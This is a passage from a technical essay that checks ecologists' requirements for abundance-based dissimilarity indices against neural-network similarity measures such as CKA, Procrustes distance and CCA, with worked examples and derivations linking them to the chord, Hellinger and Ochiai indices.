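| Euclidean distance | I | P4, P5, P7, P8, P9 | P13, P14 |
| Manhattan distance | I | P4, P5, P7, P8, P9 | P13 (square root) |
| Modified mean character difference | I | P5, P8, P9 | P10 |
| Species profile distance | I | P5, P6, P7 | P11, P13, P14 |
| Chord, Hellinger | II | none | P10, P11, P13, P14 |
| Coefficient of divergence | III | none | P10, P13 |
| Bray-Curtis, Canberra, Wishart | III | none | P10, P13 (square root) |
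| Whittaker's index | III | none | P10, P11, P13 (square root) |
| Kulczynski | III | none | P10 |
| Abundance-based Jaccard, Sørensen and Ochiai | IV | none | P10, P11, P12 |
| Chi-square distance | V | P5 | P13, P14 |

Eleven coefficients have all nine required properties, and the last column can be used to choose between them. Chord and Hellinger distances (type II) suit ordination because ordinary statistical methods work directly on the transformed abundances. Type IV coefficients correct for undersampling but cannot be drawn on a map without distortion. Most type III coefficients respond to differences in total abundance. Legendre and De Cáceres advise against one of them, Kulczynski, for general use because it has no unique advantage.

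The chi-square distance lacks only P5, but ecologists had used it widely because it underlies correspondence analysis, a popular ordination method. It compares proportions and divides each squared difference by the species' total abundance in the whole table, so rare species count for more. In another of the test tables, two sites have abundances (1, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0), and two others have (0, 1, 40, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 40). The first two have the same species but are 2.21 apart, farther than the last two, which share no species and are 2.05 apart. This happens because the species that dominate the last two sites are abundant and therefore count for little. The distance between two sites also depends on which other sites are in the table, as UW Pressbooks notes.

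The eleven coefficients that pass ranked sites similarly when Legendre and De Cáceres applied them to a survey of 27 fish species at 29 sites along the Doubs, a river on the French-Swiss border. With each coefficient, they calculated every site's contribution to beta diversity, which is the site's squared distance from the average composition divided by the sum of these squared distances over all sites. The mean Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.905. A high contribution marks an unusual site, and on this river such sites included both clean upstream stretches with trout and polluted ones further down.

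This is encouraging, but the data come from one river. A site's contribution also averages over its differences from all the other sites, so two coefficients can agree on it and still disagree about particular pairs. Legendre and De Cáceres compared only the coefficients that pass, so, without the other five, we can't tell how much of the agreement is due to the requirements.

### A dispute about monotonicity

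Ricotta (2019) argues in *Can we trust the chord (and the Hellinger) distance?* that these two distances do not satisfy P3. Suppose one site has abundances (10, 20, 30) and a second has five times as many of each species, (50, 100, 150). Their proportions are identical, so the chord distance is 0. If 20 organisms of the first species move from the second site to the first, both sites have 30 of that species and the other differences are unchanged, so the sites should be more alike. The Euclidean distance falls from 149.7 to 144.2, but the chord distance rises from 0 to 0.52.

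Legendre and De Cáceres had changed the abundances at one site only, and had checked P3 on simulated series of sites rather than proving it. But the problem also arises when only one site changes. If 20 organisms of the first species are removed from the richer site, the difference in that species' abundance halves, yet the chord distance rises from 0 to 0.11. P3 conflicts with P11 because, if an index ignores total abundance and is zero only when proportions match, any change to a single species in a pair like this one must raise it, even a change that brings the abundances closer together.

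An ecologist who cares only about proportions can accept this, since the proportions did become less alike. But P3 is worded in terms of absolute abundances, and it cannot be required of every index if the chord distance is to stay on the list of suitable indices.

### Twenty-nine metrics in simulated communities

In *Measuring β-diversity with species abundance data*, Barwell, Isaac and Kunin (2015) tested 29 metrics, of which 24 use abundances and five use mainly the presence or absence of species. They started from an artificial community of 100 species and 10,000 organisms, altered it in a controlled way, and recorded how each metric responded, with 10,000 runs for each setting. They scored some properties as true or false. For others, they rescaled every metric to a maximum of 1 and measured how far it was from the ideal.

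Thirteen of their 16 conceptual properties restate ones from the 2013 list. P3, for instance, becomes two tests. A metric should rise as the ranking of species from common to rare diverges between the sites, and it should rise as one site becomes less even than the other. The three additions concern turnover, the replacement of species by others:

- The metric should rise with the share of species replaced.
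- Differences should add up along an environmental gradient. If neighbouring sites differ by 0.2, then A and C, with B between them, should differ by 0.4.
- Similarities should multiply when communities are independent draws from one well-mixed pool. If A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C should have a similarity of 0.64 and differ by 0.36.

Two further properties concern sampling: a metric should not change when both samples shrink, or when one is smaller than the other.

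Nine metrics passed every true-or-false test, and Euclidean distance came last in the overall ranking. The abundance-based versions of Jaccard and Sørensen, which pass in the 2013 table, failed both tests of response to abundance. They use only the combined proportion of organisms that belong to shared species, so two sites with the same species list count as identical even if their abundances differ greatly.

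For thirteen of the 29 metrics, another metric did at least as well on every conceptual and sampling property. The thirteen include Bray-Curtis, which UW Pressbooks recommends for community data on the strength of older comparisons. Horn's index, which derives from Shannon's, equalled or beat it on every test. The ordinary presence-absence forms of Jaccard and Sørensen are also among the thirteen, since an index called β-sim equalled or beat both. (Chord and Hellinger distance were not among the 29.)

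Bray-Curtis did worse than Horn's index on only three properties: the two sampling properties and independence from differences in total abundance (P11). Legendre and De Cáceres had left P11 to the user, but Barwell and colleagues call both P10 and P11 important whatever the application. Bray-Curtis's sensitivity to total abundance is an advantage for an ecologist who wants to count a site as changed when it has lost half its organisms. So doing worse on a list of requirements is a good reason to drop an index only if the user accepts the whole list.

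Barwell and colleagues also measure five "personality" properties, but leave it to the user to decide which values are best. Two concern nestedness, where one site's species are a subset of the other's. If a site loses 90 of its 100 species and gains none, the difference between before and after is 0.90 on the Jaccard index and 0.82 on the Sørensen index. It is 0 on β-sim, which counts only the replacement of species. That may suit someone comparing regions that differ in richness, but it would be a poor way to monitor extinctions. Another two properties compare the effect of shifts in abundance with that of replacing species, and the last compares the effect of replacing a rare species with that of replacing a common one.

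### Rare species and small samples

The more weight an index gives to rare species, the larger the sample the ecologist needs. A small sample misses many rare species, and chance partly determines which ones. Two small samples from the same forest will therefore contain different rare species, and an index that counts every species equally will show a difference that isn't there. An index that gives rare species almost no weight avoids this error, but it also barely changes when a rare species is actually lost.

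| Metric | Error when both samples shrink | Effect of replacing the rarest species, relative to the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| Morisita | 0.016 | 0.0000 |
| Horn | 0.136 | 0.0007 |
| β-sim | 0.149 | 1 |
| Bray-Curtis | 0.169 | 0.0007 |
| Jaccard (presence-absence) | 0.185 | 1 |
| Canberra | 0.226 | 1 |

In Barwell and colleagues' simulations, the rarest species had a single organism and the most common had 1,450. Morisita's index was by far the least affected by small samples, and it barely responded to the replacement of the rarest species. The indices in the middle of the table follow this trade-off only loosely. β-sim gives all species equal weight but has a smaller error than Bray-Curtis, so some indices are less sensitive to rare species without being much more robust to small samples.

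This is again the choice of the order q. Barwell and colleagues link Sørensen's index to richness (order 0), Horn's to Shannon's index (order 1) and Morisita's to the Gini-Simpson index (order 2). They recommend Morisita's index where samples are small or where changes in the dominant species matter most, for example in studies of how an ecosystem functions. For choosing a network of nature reserves that together protect as many species as possible, where rare species matter more, they favour β-sim, provided that the sampling is thorough.

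### How far ecologists agree

The minimum requirements in the 2013 paper now also appear in teaching material and software. UW Pressbooks gives that paper as the reading for its chapter on distance measures, and teaches the same three-site example as QCBS. In *LGTransforms*, the documentation for an R function, Guenard, Legendre and Pages warn that the Euclidean metric's properties are generally inadequate for species abundances. The function applies transformations, including the chord and Hellinger transformations, that Legendre and Gallagher (2001) proposed to solve this problem in *Ecologically meaningful transformations for ordination of species data*.

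Some indices excluded from the list are still in use. Greenacre (2017), for example, counts the chi-square distance among the classical approaches to ordination, alongside Hellinger. Even P4 is disputed, since UW Pressbooks mentions research in which shared absences were informative, in data sets where sites had few species in common.

No single index came out best, and Legendre and De Cáceres say that none suits every occasion. The result also depends on how the abundances are transformed. The software maker PRIMER-e shows that taking the fourth root of the abundances before calculating Bray-Curtis changes which pairs of samples are most similar. Without the transformation, the dissimilarities depended heavily on one very numerous species of worm. An ecologist who reports "the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity" has therefore also decided how much weight to give rare species, perhaps without noticing.

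Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, think that such disagreement is permanent. They call diversity an essentially contested concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts, such as fairness, that reasonable people keep disagreeing about because they value different things. They consider beta diversity especially contentious. Some ecologists define it as a region's diversity minus the average diversity of its sites, and others as the region's diversity divided by that average. If one region has 100 species and its sites average 50, and another has 20 species and its sites average 10, the first has five times as much beta diversity by subtraction (50 against 10), but both have a beta diversity of 2 by division.

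Bocchi argues in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices* that a concept is not unsound just because it has many conflicting measures. Newman and Peres-Neto offer a way to limit the disagreement. They separate technical requirements, which any usable measure should meet, from value judgements, such as how much a rare species should count. More mathematics cannot settle the value judgements, so they ask ecologists to state them openly. They class the replication principle as technical, but concede that accepting it already favours division over subtraction.

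## Which of the ecologists' requirements carry over to neural networks?

An ecologist who finds Scots pine in two forests knows that it is the same species in both. Dissimilarity indices depend on this, because they compare each species' abundance in one forest with its abundance in the other. The units of two separately trained networks don't correspond in this way, so we have to decide what to treat as a species before we can check CKA or Procrustes distance against the ecologists' requirements.

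The inputs are all that the two networks have in common, but treating them as species, with the squared size of an input's activations as its abundance, would ignore how each network groups them. Two networks would count as identical whenever they responded equally strongly to each input, even if one grouped cats with dogs and the other grouped cats with lorries.

The kernel matrix offers something better. Most of the argument has been published in pieces, but apparently nobody has applied the ecologists' full list of requirements to these measures, so this derivation is new and not an established result.

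### Patterns over inputs as species

An eigenvector of the kernel matrix K is a list of n numbers, one per input, that K scales by a constant, the eigenvalue. We can read it as a pattern over the inputs. The activations spread out along some direction, with inputs that have positive entries on one side and negative entries on the other, and the eigenvalue measures the variance along that direction. A network's patterns are perpendicular to each other, and it has at most as many patterns as units. Since the entries refer to inputs, we can compare patterns from networks of any width.

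We can treat each pattern as a species and its share of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, as its abundance. Pasarkar and Dieng needed only the eigenvalues to measure the diversity of a single collection, but comparing two networks also requires the patterns.

In the four-input example, the rectangle X, the square Y and the line Z turn out to have the same patterns in different amounts:

| Pattern | Entries for a, b, c, d | Share in X | Share in Y | Share in Z |
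|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long side of the rectangle | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Short side of the rectangle | ½, −½, ½, −½ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The analogy is limited because these patterns depend on which inputs the researcher chose, while a species exists whether or not anyone samples it. Also, when two patterns have equal variance, as in the square, any two perpendicular mixtures of the two could replace them without changing the scores.

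### The chord, Hellinger and Ochiai indices in disguise

Write uᵢ and λᵢ for the patterns and eigenvalues of X, and vⱼ and μⱼ for those of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA equals

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

where ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the cosine of the angle between two patterns. Suppose the two models have the same patterns. The squared cosine is then 1 for a pattern with itself and 0 otherwise, so most of the double sum disappears. Dividing the eigenvalues by their totals gives

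CKA = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² √Σqᵢ²)

This is the cosine between two lists of abundances, and Orlóci's chord distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine). CKA is therefore chord distance turned into a similarity.

We call ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), the number subtracted in the Procrustes distance formula, the Procrustes similarity. With shared patterns, the singular values of XᵀY are √(λᵢμᵢ), so the similarity is Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) and the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). Expanding the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)², gives the same expression, so the two distances are equal.

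Finally, we can whiten both representations before computing CKA, which means rescaling them so that every direction with any variance at all has the same variance. Abundance no longer matters, only presence. If the models share a patterns, and b and c patterns occur only in the first and only in the second, CKA becomes

a / √((a + b)(a + c))

which is Ochiai's index, a presence-absence measure from 1957. It is the geometric mean of the two proportions of shared species.

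Legendre and De Cáceres note that Hellinger distance is chord distance computed on the square roots of the abundances, and that both distances depend only on Ochiai's index when the data are presences and absences. The same steps lead from CKA to Procrustes to the whitened score. Two more measures from the four-input example have ecological counterparts.

| Measure | Value when the models share patterns | Ecological counterpart |
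|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Σpᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² √Σqᵢ²) | Cosine behind chord distance |
| Procrustes similarity | Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) | 1 minus half the squared Hellinger distance |
| CKA after whitening | a / √((a + b)(a + c)) | Ochiai's index |
| Average CCA | a divided by the smaller of a + b and a + c | 1 minus β-sim |
| Regression, X as target | Sum of pᵢ over the patterns that Y also has | Share of a site's organisms that belong to shared species |

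The formulas reproduce the earlier scores. For example, CKA for the rectangle and the line is 0.8/√0.68 = 0.970. The formulas also show why average CCA gave this pair a perfect 1, even though the line has lost one of the rectangle's two patterns. Like β-sim, average CCA responds to replacement but not to loss. The whitened score for this pair is 1/√2, or 0.71.

### Replacing a weak feature

Suppose 90% of a model's variance lies in one pattern and 10% in another. After an update, the strong pattern is unchanged, but a new pattern has replaced the weak one. The abundances are (0.9, 0.1, 0) before and (0.9, 0, 0.1) after.

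- Linear CKA is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988.
- Procrustes similarity is √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.90.
- CKA after whitening is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5.

Half of the model's features have changed, but CKA has fallen by only about 0.01. CKA squares the abundances, so the weak pattern that was replaced has a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.81 for the strong one.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the general rule in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They replace one principal component of a data set (a "pattern" in the terms used here) with random noise of the same variance. Procrustes similarity then falls by roughly the component's share of the total variance, whereas CKA falls by the component's share of the sum of the squared variances. The rule closely matched the scores they computed on five sets of recordings from monkey brains.

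Many weak features can have almost no effect on CKA, even when together they account for much of the variance. Suppose one model has a single pattern. In a second model, that pattern accounts for half of the variance, and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 patterns that the first model lacks. CKA between the two models is 0.9995, while Procrustes similarity is 0.71 and the whitened score is 0.03.

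### When the patterns differ

Real networks do not have exactly the same patterns. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The strongest patterns largely agreed, but the agreement covered far fewer dimensions than the layers had. It covered about ten dimensions in the last hidden layer, which has 64 units.

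Ecologists face a milder form of this problem when two sites have different but related species. Pavoine and Ricotta, in *Functional and phylogenetic similarity among communities*, extend Ochiai's index to this case. With abundances xᵢ at one site and zⱼ at the other, and a similarity σᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pair of species, their index is

Σ xᵢzⱼσᵢⱼ / (√Σxᵢxⱼσᵢⱼ √Σzᵢzⱼσᵢⱼ)

With variance shares as the abundances and squared cosines ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² as the similarities, the ecological formula becomes the general formula for CKA. Different patterns within one network are perpendicular, so their similarities are zero and the two sums in the denominator reduce to Σpᵢ² and Σqⱼ². CKA therefore needs no shared list of species, because it treats each pattern of one network as partly the same species as several patterns of the other, to the degree that they overlap.

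Procrustes similarity fits less neatly. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) proves that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, a quantity from quantum information theory, between the two kernel matrices. We can therefore compute it from their eigenvectors and eigenvalues without rotating anything. The paper also shows that the Hellinger correspondence is exact when the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, because CKA computed on their square roots then equals Procrustes similarity. Otherwise, this CKA value is a lower bound on Procrustes similarity.

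Suppose both models keep variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1, but the second model's patterns are even mixtures of the first's. With the four inputs, the second model's strong pattern would separate a from d and leave b and c in the middle. Every squared cosine is 0.5, so CKA is 0.5/0.82 = 0.61. Procrustes similarity is 0.82, just above the 0.80 from the square-rooted kernels. The whitened score is 1, since the two models span the same plane. The three scores are in the reverse of their order in the replacement example, so neither CKA nor the whitened score is always the stricter measure. CKA falls only slightly when weak features change, but much more when the strongest ones do.

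Harvey and colleagues conclude that CKA and Procrustes similarity constrain each other only loosely. In their examples, the scores can differ by a factor of two or three.

### Checking the requirements

**Features absent from both models.** A pattern with no variance in either model adds zero to every sum, so it does not affect any of the five measures. This matters more for networks than for lakes. With 10,000 inputs there are 9,999 independent patterns after centring, and a layer of 64 units can contain at most 64 of them. If two such layers each contained 64 patterns and shared none, 9,871 would be absent from both. An index that counted shared absences as agreement, as ecology's simple matching coefficient does, would give the layers a similarity of 98.7%.

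The requirement means that adding a unit that never responds should not change the measured similarity. Average CCA meets it only if the software divides by the number of directions with nonzero variance rather than by the number of units. The original form of RSA does not meet it, because a silent unit can change the correlation between the activations of two inputs. For example, if the activations are (1, 2) and (2, 1), their correlation is −1, but adding a third unit that is silent for both inputs changes it to 0.5.

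The ecologists also require that a feature equally abundant in both models should make them more alike. Procrustes similarity always meets this requirement. If a new pattern takes up a share s of both models, a similarity of P becomes (1 − s)P + s. But CKA can fall. If the model with 1,000 weak extra patterns and its one-pattern counterpart both gain a new shared pattern that takes up half of their variance, CKA drops from 0.9995 to 0.949. This happens because the old strong pattern has different shares in the two models, which CKA barely reflects until there is another strong pattern to compare it with.

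Chord distance can go wrong in a similar way, although Legendre and De Cáceres say it has the property. Sites with abundances (1, 2) and (2, 4) are at distance 0, but adding one organism of the same new species to each site increases the distance to 0.20.

**Maximum difference when nothing is shared.** If every pattern of one model is perpendicular to every pattern of the other, XᵀY = 0 and all five scores are zero, their lowest possible value. If we divided each kernel matrix by the sum of its eigenvalues and then took the Euclidean distance, two models with no patterns in common could come out closer than two with the same patterns. The species profile distance has the same flaw. CKA avoids it by dividing each kernel matrix by its norm.

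RSA has no fixed score for networks with nothing in common, even with squared Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. If one network has only the long-side pattern and another has only the short-side pattern, the score is −0.5. If the first network also has the remaining pattern, (½, −½, −½, ½), at equal strength, the score is −1.

"Nothing in common" also has a narrow, linear meaning. Suppose eight inputs form four pairs of duplicates. One network maps the pairs to 3, 1, −1 and −3 on a line, and another maps them to 1, −3, 3 and −1. CKA and Procrustes similarity are both zero, but neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 1, its maximum, because each input's nearest neighbour is its duplicate in both networks.

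**Added unique features.** Suppose one model gains a pattern that neither model had. XᵀY gains only zeros, while the model's total variance grows, so CKA and Procrustes similarity fall. The whitened score falls because b or c rises by one. Average CCA never rises, but it stays the same if the wider model gains the pattern, and the regression score stays the same if the predictor gains it. RSA fails again because its score can rise. In the example that scored −1, tripling the variance of one of the first network's two patterns raises the score to −0.76, even though the other network has neither pattern.

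**Replicated and duplicated features.** Ecologists require that duplicating every species leave an index unchanged. If each pattern in both models is split into two patterns with half the variance each, the similarity measures don't change, because every sum in their formulas keeps its value or changes by a factor that cancels. Duplicating every unit of a layer doubles the kernel matrix, which doesn't affect measures that ignore the matrix's overall scale.

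Copying a single unit can lower CKA. If the rectangle's second unit appears four times, the variance along the short side quadruples and the rectangle becomes a square. CKA between the original layer and this version is 0.857, although the copies add no new information. CCA and the whitened score stay at 1. Leinster and Cobbold's condition on identical species doesn't settle which measure is right, because it concerns a species that is split in two, with its organisms divided between the halves. The equivalent for a unit is to replace it with two copies, each divided by √2. This leaves the kernel matrix unchanged, so CKA and Procrustes satisfy the condition. A full-strength copy corresponds to new organisms arriving, which an ecologist would expect to change the proportions.

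**Units and total magnitude.** All five measures divide by the magnitude of each model's representation, so their values stay the same when the units change in both models or the total magnitude changes in one. Procrustes distance without scaling to unit norm meets neither requirement.

| Requirement | CKA | Procrustes, unit norm | CKA after whitening | Average CCA | Regression, X as target | Status for networks |
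|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features absent from both change nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | keep |
| A feature added equally to both never lowers the score | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | keep |
| Lowest score when nothing is shared | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | keep |
| Features added to one model never raise the score | yes | yes | yes | yes, but can ignore them | yes, but ignores those only in Y | keep |
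| Replicating every feature changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | loses its point |
| Copying one unit at full strength changes nothing | no | no | yes | yes | only in Y | a choice |
| A common change of units changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | loses its point |
| Scaling one whole model changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | a choice |

Symmetry, which regression lacks, and the geometric properties that ecologists want for drawing maps raise separate questions, and so does correction for undersampling.

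Two requirements can't help anyone choose a measure, because all the measures in the table meet them. A common change of measurement units is also the wrong concern for networks. Switching from grams to milligrams rescales every species by the same factor, but each neuron can have its own scale, since the next layer can compensate by changing its weights. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores both rotations and the separate rescaling of individual features must ignore every invertible linear map. This is a much larger concession than ecologists make when they ignore the difference between grams and milligrams.

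Whether a measure should be sensitive to total magnitude remains a choice, as it was for ecologists. Someone who wants to know whether a layer's activations have doubled in size needs the unscaled Procrustes distance.

### How much should a weak feature count?

CKA and Procrustes similarity have nearly the same entries in the table, yet CKA gave 0.988 and Procrustes 0.90 for the same replacement. They differ in how much weight they give to weak features, which the ecologists' list doesn't specify either. For example, chord and Hellinger distances have identical entries in Legendre and De Cáceres's table, although they weight rare species differently.

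For shared patterns, a single formula covers all three main measures:

Σ(pᵢqᵢ)ᵗ / √(Σpᵢ²ᵗ × Σqᵢ²ᵗ)

Setting t = 1 gives CKA and t = ½ gives Procrustes similarity. As t approaches 0, the formula approaches the whitened score. In the replacement example, t = ¼ would give 0.75. The sums in the denominator also appear in the Hill number of order 2t, so CKA, Procrustes similarity and the whitened score correspond to orders 2, 1 and 0, which are the orders of Simpson's index, Shannon's index and richness. The ecologists' trade-off also applies, since at t = 0 a direction that contains only a trace of noise counts as much as the strongest one.

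Researchers have built similar adjustable measures without drawing on ecology. Williams and colleagues partially whiten a representation, with a parameter α that gives a version of CCA at 0 and Procrustes at 1. Kornblith and colleagues describe a measure that varies between the whitened score and CKA. It weights each pattern by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and κ is a constant, so patterns with much less variance than κ hardly count. They considered this measure less useful for exploring networks because the choice of κ makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous, but they acknowledged that weightings other than CKA's might be more appropriate in some settings.

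The dial can be interpreted as a penalty on large decoder weights. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures amount to the average agreement between linear decoders fitted to the two representations, across many possible decoding targets. The measures differ in how they penalise large weights. A decoder needs large weights to read a weak feature, so a heavier penalty makes such a feature count less. If no penalty seems justified, one can ignore variance altogether. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Under that definition, a feature with a millionth of the variance counts in full if nothing else in the layer contains the same information.

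Ecologists can at least say what a rare species is worth for a given purpose, such as choosing nature reserves. In a neural network, a feature's low variance is poor evidence that it is unimportant. Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to raise its similarity to monkey brain recordings. When they maximised CKA, the adjusted data reproduced the highest-variance components early and the low-variance ones only at scores close to 1. In one data set, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even as CKA approached 1, a decoder identified which of the two the task required less accurately from the optimised data than from the real neurons.

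## Which changes to a representation should a measure ignore?

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity ignore rotations, while average CCA and the whitened score ignore every invertible linear map. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2017 about which of these a measure should ignore, and some use measures that change under rotation.

### From permutations to all linear maps

Every permutation is a rotation, and every rotation is an invertible linear map, so a measure that ignores a broader kind of change also ignores the narrower kinds within it. The table shows which of these changes each measure ignores when representations are centred and scaled to unit norm. It covers the main measures that Klabunde and colleagues survey, plus the whitened score.

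| Changes ignored | Measures |
|---|---|
| Permutation | Soft matching distance |
| Permutation, and rescaling of single units | Correlation match |
| Rotation | Linear CKA, Procrustes distance, SVCCA, RSA and neighbour overlap with Euclidean distance |
| Any invertible linear map of the predictor, but only rotation of the target | Linear regression |
| Any invertible linear map | Average CCA, CKA after whitening |

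Soft matching distance pairs the units of two layers, splitting a unit among several partners if the layers differ in width. Correlation match pairs units that respond alike and averages their correlations. Doubling one unit's activations doesn't change its correlations with other units, so correlation match also ignores the rescaling of single units. This suits networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, because the next layer's weights can compensate for the rescaling.

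SVCCA drops the directions with the least variance in each representation, usually keeping 99% of the total variance, and then applies CCA. A linear map can change which directions have the least variance, so SVCCA is not invariant to all linear maps, even though CCA is.

### The argument against full linear invariance

Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, argued that a measure should ignore invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo them. That layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, the product is still XW, so the network's outputs stay the same.

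Kornblith and colleagues replied by proving that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between full-rank representations. Let X and Y be two such representations, with one row for each of the n inputs. Full rank here means that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. We can therefore add rows below X and Y until they become square invertible matrices X⁺ and Y⁺. The matrix A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is then invertible and satisfies X⁺A = Y⁺. The top n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so the measure must give X and Y the same score against any third representation.

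Centring lowers the highest possible rank by one, so in practice the problem begins with n − 1 units. With three inputs and two units, for example, each representation is a triangle. An invertible linear map can turn any triangle into any other, so average CCA is 1 for every such pair of networks. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than there were images in the training set. To compare such layers, a linearly invariant measure would need more inputs than the training set contains.

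The theorem alone doesn't settle which changes a measure should ignore, because a researcher can often use more inputs than units. Text is plentiful, so this is easy for a language model with a few thousand units per layer.

Their other objection is that training depends on scale. Suppose we train a linear readout by gradient descent on the four-input rectangle from earlier, which has a variance of 4 along its long side and 1 along its short side. With a step size of 0.2, each step multiplies the remaining error in the readout's weights by 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 along the long side and by 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 along the short side. After five steps, 0.03% of the error remains along the long side and 33% along the short side. An invertible map can turn the rectangle into the square, where 33% remains along both sides. The two readouts would make the same predictions after unlimited steps, but training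 usually stops earlier.

Kornblith and colleagues add that scale carries useful information. Distances between inputs depend mostly on the strongest directions, which separately trained networks largely share. Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, compares activations in a way that depends on such distances. CCA would score two networks that match only in their strongest directions the same as two that match only in their weakest.

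Rotations avoid these problems because they preserve every distance. They also leave gradient descent unaffected if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. Kornblith and colleagues say a measure should also ignore uniform scaling, but not the rescaling of single features, because a measure that ignored both rotation and feature rescaling would ignore every invertible linear transformation.

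The argument from training assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so rotating the activations can change the course of training.

### Does training fix the scale of each direction?

If the next layer can undo any invertible linear map, the scale of a direction might depend only on the starting weights. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every output the same.

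Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, removes most of this freedom. If two positive numbers e and w must multiply to 1, then e² + w² is smallest when both equal 1. Similarly, the penalty is smallest when E and W share the scale evenly. Rotations don't change the size of the weights, so the penalty doesn't restrict them. Shi and colleagues prove that, with weight decay, all the best solutions for a given training sample have the same kernel matrix. In an idealised version of gradient descent without weight decay, any imbalance between E and W in the starting weights persists throughout training. Two runs then almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much training data is used.

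The experiments supported the theorem. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples onwards. Several predictions failed in image networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the result may not fully generalise. But it suggests that Kornblith's argument for rotation as the right invariance depends on something in training fixing the scale of each direction. Without that, CKA would partly measure the starting weights.

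### What the outputs leave undetermined

Some researchers start from the model's behaviour instead and ask which representations are compatible with it. The last layer of a language model turns a text x into a list of m numbers, f(x), called its embedding. Each possible next token y has its own list of m numbers, g(y), called its unembedding. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

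Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves all the logits unchanged. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under a mild condition, this is the only freedom. To see why, choose a reference token y₀. Then

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model, with embeddings f′ and unembeddings g′, gives every token the same probability as the first, then (g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x) must be the same for both models. For m chosen tokens y, let L be the matrix with columns g(y) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ, and A is the same for every x. This result assumes that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span all m dimensions.

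A measure that isn't invariant to linear maps can therefore show a difference between two models whose outputs are always identical. If one model's embeddings formed the rectangle and another's formed the square, their linear CKA would be 0.857, even if their unembeddings gave both models the same output probabilities.

Two real models never have exactly the same output probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove an approximate version of the result. They centre each model's logits and define the logit distance d as the root mean squared distance between the two models' lists of logits. If both models have m-dimensional embeddings, then

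average CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. With 50 dimensions and d² = 1, the bound is 0.9 if μ is 0.2. If μ is 0.02 or less, it guarantees nothing.

The usual measure of difference between probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, gives no such guarantee. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their embeddings close together, because large differences in the logits of very unlikely tokens barely affect it. If every token has a probability of at least τ, Nielsen and colleagues show that d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

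They also tested this on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified bird images into 33 classes, and its embeddings also encoded 33 attributes such as crest colour.

| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Average CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
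| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 0.03. The KL student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but a probe could recover almost nothing about the birds' attributes from its representation. Average CCA was low for this student and high for the student that kept most of the attributes, which is what we would want from a measure for this purpose.

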